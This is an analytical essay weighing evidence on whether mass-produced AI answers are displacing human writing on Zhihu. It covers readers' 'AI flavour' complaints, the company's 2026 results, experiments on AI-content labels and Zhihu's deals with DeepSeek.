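Critics argue that mass-produced AI answers are crowding out the human writing that gave people a reason to visit Zhihu. The company replies that its supply of good writing is growing and that users spend as much time on the site as before. Neither the critics nor Zhihu, in its interim results for 2026, gives the share of answers written by AI. The critics rely mostly on their impressions as readers. The company's figures measure quality and attention, which are poor evidence of whether a person or AI wrote an answer.

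### Answers with an "AI flavour"

Chinese readers call the recognisable style of chatbot prose "AI flavour" (AI味). 怪哥 (2026), in *DeepSeek能拯救知乎吗？*, a column for a product managers' website, complained of sometimes scrolling through several Zhihu answers full of familiar AI phrasing. The answers ran to thousands of characters and looked thorough but taught the reader little. The columnist asked why anyone would open Zhihu if AI writes the answers there as well as on DeepSeek. This is one reader's impression, and the column does not identify a particular answer or count how many looked machine-written.

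BestHub's *How AI Is Polluting the Internet* describes an account called 百变人生 that replied to questions within one or two minutes, often with unverified information. Microsoft's search engine Bing gave an unhedged answer to a question about a cable car on Elephant Trunk Mountain and linked to AI text from this account. Zhihu eventually muted the account. BestHub is a minor technology site and describes only one account, so its story is weak evidence of how common such accounts are.

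Readers also disagree about what AI flavour is. In *一股子AI味儿*, Wang Zhiyuan (2026) asked more than twenty acquaintances and got two quite different answers. Some meant a text's form, such as a tidy structure, a transition in every paragraph and very correct wording. Others meant that the text was accurate but empty, with no specific scene or sign of a person behind it. Wang described a primary school pupil who wrote on Xiaohongshu about handing in a blank exam paper. Adults suspected AI because the post had numbered points and careful punctuation, and the account never posted again.

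Style may be an especially poor guide to whether an answer on Zhihu is AI-written. *ChatGPT机器回答与知乎人工回答的比较* (施 and 许, 2024) compared ChatGPT's replies with highly upvoted human answers to the same questions on Zhihu, and found that the two had similar features in form, content, emotion and reasoning. The quality of ChatGPT's replies varied by topic, and some contained false information. The abstract gives no sample size, and chatbots have changed a lot since. Still, if even early chatbot answers resembled the ones Zhihu's users upvote, readers will suspect some human answers of being machine-written and upvote some machine-written ones.

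Zhihu's chief executive, Zhou Yuan, responded to the complaint about fake human voices in an August 2025 interview with the business news site KrASIA. He said the company would "categorically refuse to let AI-generated content masquerade as human" (Cheng, 2025, *After three profitable quarters, Zhihu says its trust-first model is paying off*). He warned that a flood of fake voices would destroy trust and drive real users away, and promised that all AI-generated content would carry a label. KrASIA published the interview in partnership with Zhihu, so it is better evidence of the company's position than of its success. Zhou gave no figure for how much unlabelled AI text gets through.

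The company has since explained more clearly which AI text it objects to. Zhihu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes low-quality AI content as lacking "factual grounding, professional judgment or meaningful information". This is close to the complaint about empty answers, and a text would not fit the description just because it was tidy. The company also said it had improved its methods for disclosing and identifying AI content during those six months, but gave no results.

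### Human answers buried under mass-produced ones

怪哥's second complaint is that a person may spend three hours on an answer that soon disappears among several hundred produced by AI. Meng Lu, a management scholar at Wuhan University, made a similar argument about question-and-answer sites in general in *“人工智能污染”来袭，如何应对* (2026), a Guangming Daily discussion with three academics. Meng argued that mass production can win more exposure because generating another answer costs almost nothing and recommendation systems tend to favour accounts that post often. The argument does not establish that this happens on Zhihu, where the outcome depends on how the site ranks answers.

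Zhihu replies that its ranking pushes such material down. In 2026 it described an assessment system that is built around a large language model and also checks content against outside evidence. If the system works, a page could contain hundreds of bad answers that few people see. Zhihu has not published a test of how often the system ranks a fluent but made-up answer above one from a real expert.

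On its second-quarter results call, Zhihu (2026) reported that the daily creation of high-quality content had grown by more than 16%. This suggests that people are still posting material the company rates highly. But Zhihu did not define "high-quality" on the call, and a polished AI answer might qualify. The number of good answers can also rise while their share falls. If a site goes from 100 good and 100 poor answers a day to 116 good and 200 poor, good answers have grown by 16% but their share has dropped from 50% to 37%.

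On the same call, Zhihu said average time spent was about 39 minutes a day, broadly unchanged. That is evidence against a sudden collapse in interest among remaining users. It doesn't measure whether they enjoyed what they read, since someone who must read five empty answers to find a useful one may stay just as long. The average also excludes people who have left. Zhihu wrote that its monthly active users had remained stable in the first half of 2026, but gave no number in its review of the period.

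Removal figures do not measure the share of AI text among the answers still on Zhihu either. Based on the totals in its annual report, Zhihu's content grew by about 218,000 pieces a day in 2025. The site blocked an average of 16,000 AI items a day, equal to about 7% of that growth, but this counts only the items it caught. The share among the remaining answers could be much lower or much higher.

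### Writers who lose readers and income

Zhihu's writers depend on readers for attention and, in some cases, money. 怪哥 argues that if people can read the substance of a Zhihu answer inside DeepSeek, few will open the original, and fewer experts will spend hours writing one. Peng Chenming of the University of International Business and Economics argued more generally in Guangming Daily that laborious work such as checking facts is no longer rewarded in proportion to the effort, which encourages writers to chase volume. Neither names a Zhihu writer who has lost income or quit, so the complaint is still a prediction based on incentives.

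Zhihu replies that attribution will bring readers back. According to 凤凰网's *知乎与DeepSeek达成内容合作，AI回答将标注来源* (2026), its 27 November deal with DeepSeek is meant to keep writing linked to the person who shared it when an AI answer uses it. This helps writers only if readers click the link. 凤凰网's report mentions no payment to authors, and the deal is too new for useful figures on visits.

Zhihu also points to its "honored creators", whose number rose by 9.8% year on year in the first half of 2026. This is a reason to doubt that experts are leaving in large numbers. But the growth was much slower than the 29.4% reported for 2025, and Zhihu had added two new categories of certification, one for research and competition achievements and one for open-source projects. The count also doesn't show how many of these people still write.

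怪哥 also connects AI with Zhihu's lost revenue. Third-quarter revenue fell from 1,022 million yuan in 2023 to 659 million in 2026, and the annual totals in Zhihu's filings show a similar drop, from 4,199 million in 2023 to 2,749 million in 2025. Bad answers are only one possible cause, because readers might leave for a quicker chatbot even if people wrote every answer on Zhihu. 怪哥 accepts this, and also blames short videos, Xiaohongshu, and poor training courses that outside firms sold using their links with Zhihu. The company attributed much of its decline in early 2026 to changes in its advertising and vocational training businesses.

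Revenue has also stopped falling, at least for now. Lee, in *Is Zhihu powerless against the AI onslaught?*, reported a 22% drop in revenue for the third quarter of 2025. A year later revenue was almost unchanged, at 658.6 million yuan compared with 658.9 million, according to 凤凰网's *知乎第三季度总收入6.6亿元，净亏损为4860万元* (2026). Zhihu averaged 14.1 million paying members, up from 13.1 million in the first half of the year. But many of them pay for fiction, so this is weak evidence about the quality of answers.

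*The Impact of Generative AI on User-Generated Content* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 clearly replaced some standardised answers on Stack Exchange sites but had little effect on complex, exploratory questions. The study covered 1.1 million questions and answers from 48 sites in the network, before and after the releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It compared eight sites, including those for English and mathematics, with a control group built from the other 40. If Zhihu is similar, writers who explain textbook formulas will lose readers sooner than those who describe ten years of running a factory.

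### Disclosed help and the cost of honesty

Many people have good reasons to write with AI. Wang argues that office workers who use it to sort notes and organize an argument are doing their jobs, and that the fault lies in posting its first draft unchanged. Zhou similarly wants AI to handle tasks such as fact-checking and visuals so that writers can concentrate on thinking. A rule that allows such help but requires a label would, in principle, let an expert who writes badly share useful knowledge without misleading anyone.

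Readers may not reward honesty about using AI. *AI味，AI到底背不背锅？* (405游局, 2026) describes the reaction when Hu Xijin, a well-known media commentator, left a chatbot's line at the end of a post on the social network Weibo. Hu deleted the post and explained that the text was dictated, that AI had only written it up, and that all the opinions were Hu's own. Many commenters had already called AI writing plagiarism. The affair produced a new phrase, 露出豆脚, for failing to hide one's use of AI. Someone who saw this could easily conclude that the safest course is to remove traces of AI more carefully.

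The objection to labels is that they put authors who disclose AI use at a disadvantage. Suppose an answer would normally get 1,000 clicks and a label puts off 30% of readers. An author who declares AI use gets 700 clicks, while one who posts the same text without a label gets all 1,000 unless Zhihu detects it. Stricter penalties can discourage authors from hiding AI use, but only if detection works, and they also do more harm to people who wrote unaided and are wrongly flagged.

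Users are divided on the remedy. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11 about several sites, including Zhihu, Reddit and Stack Exchange. More active participants seemed to prefer stricter rules and labels, or even a ban on AI, while less active ones were more willing to let content be judged on its merits. The researchers present this pattern as speculation. They recruited partly through posts on Zhihu and Reddit and took whoever responded, so the survey doesn't show what most Zhihu users want.

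### Experiments on labels

In the one completed experiment here, labels had almost no effect on how readers judged a text. Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, recruited 957 people in China and kept 800 after removing those who had finished too quickly. Each person read four short texts about health or food: accurate and false news, and accurate and false advertising. Half the participants saw a yellow warning sign with the words "Content generated by AI". All participants rated each text for accuracy and credibility and said how willing they were to share it.

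The label had no significant overall effect on any of the three ratings. On a seven-point scale, accurate news scored 5.67 for accuracy with the label and 5.68 without it. People were slightly less willing to share accurate news with a label (5.23 against 5.39) and slightly more willing to share false news with one (4.48 against 4.25), but this interaction between the label and whether the news was true explained less than 1% of the variation.

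This is somewhat reassuring for honest authors, but it does not settle the matter for Zhihu. The participants had to read every text, whereas a Zhihu user can see a label and skip the answer. They also judged news and advertisements with no named author. A label might do more damage to a personal account of illness or work, whose value depends on someone having lived through it.

A trial designed to run on Zhihu itself would come closer. Deng Weiguang and Qian Fangxu of Hunan University registered *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* in January 2026, with five groups of 200 users:

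| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | None |
| AI-generated | None |
| AI-generated | "AI-generated" |
| AI-generated, then revised by a person | "AI-generated + manually revised" |
| AI-generated, with sources or data | "AI-generated + references/data support" |

The plan covers 40 topics, half from fields where people often ask AI questions. Matching accounts with no history or followers would post the answers at the same quiet time of day. The researchers would count likes, comments, saves and clicks, and ask users to rate credibility from 1 to 5. They scheduled the posts for 31 March to 30 April 2026. The registry entry lists no results, and the trial's status is still "in development".

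Comparing AI answers that carry the plain label with unlabelled AI answers would be most useful, because only the label differs. The more detailed labels are harder to assess because those answers also have human revisions or added sources. Posting unlabelled AI answers would break Zhihu's tagging rule unless the company made an exception.

The trial may also be too small. The researchers want to detect a difference in credibility of 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary. A simple comparison of two groups of 200 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28, so it could easily miss a smaller one unless each user rates many answers. To help set the trial's size, the researchers used an earlier finding, cited in the registration, that labels may reduce clicks by 20% to 40%, but that finding did not come from Zhihu.

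### Zhihu's mixed incentives

Zhihu plans to sell data services to AI developers, which gives it a commercial reason to keep AI answers passed off as human off the site. Meng and the other academics in Guangming Daily warned that models trained repeatedly on unfiltered AI text can lose rare information. An AI developer would therefore pay less for a collection of accounts of human experience if it suspected that chatbots had written much of it.

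Zhihu currently sells developers mostly the services of its experts, who help create new training data, design difficult tasks and judge a model's output, according to its second-quarter call. This business began to bring in revenue in the first half of 2026, but the company did not say how much. 金融界's *知乎三季度营收6.59亿元基本持平* (2026) places it in a category that also includes vocational training and consumer goods. The whole category earned 67.1 million yuan in the third quarter, about 10% of revenue. Selling human expertise may become valuable, but paid content, including fiction, and related rights still earned far more, at 394 million yuan.

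On the second-quarter call, Zhihu described its "AI content assets", whose contract value grew more than fivefold in a year, as a marketing product for brands, which pay for professional material that AI systems can understand and cite. 怪哥 treats them as content supplied to model makers, which overstates such sales. Through these contracts, Zhihu also earns money by helping advertisers influence what chatbots tell people. Clear sourcing would make this less troubling, but a reader who sees Zhihu cited in an AI answer may assume the information came from an independent expert.

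The DeepSeek deal gives Zhihu another interest in the spread of AI answers. *知乎砸15亿元布局AI，还投资了DeepSeek* (毕, 2026) reports that Zhihu had committed 1.5 billion yuan, about 35% of its cash and similar holdings, to an investment fund that now has an indirect stake in DeepSeek. The fund's stake is a low single-digit percentage and Zhihu owns less than 30% of the fund, so Zhihu's own share of DeepSeek is probably below 1%. Zhihu is also in talks about similar ways for Qwen, another Chinese AI product, to retrieve and cite its content. 凤凰网's report on the DeepSeek deal gives no price, so it is unclear whether Zhihu earns fees from it or mainly hopes for visitors.

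Zhihu promotes AI answers on its own site while asking users to value human ones. It calls its AI search a way into original content rather than a substitute for it, but readers who are satisfied with the summary don't need to open the answers below it. 毕 reported that AI search rose from about 12% of all searches on the site to 22% in the third quarter of 2026, while the number of AI searches grew by about 56%. If both figures start from the same period, total searches on Zhihu fell by about 15%.
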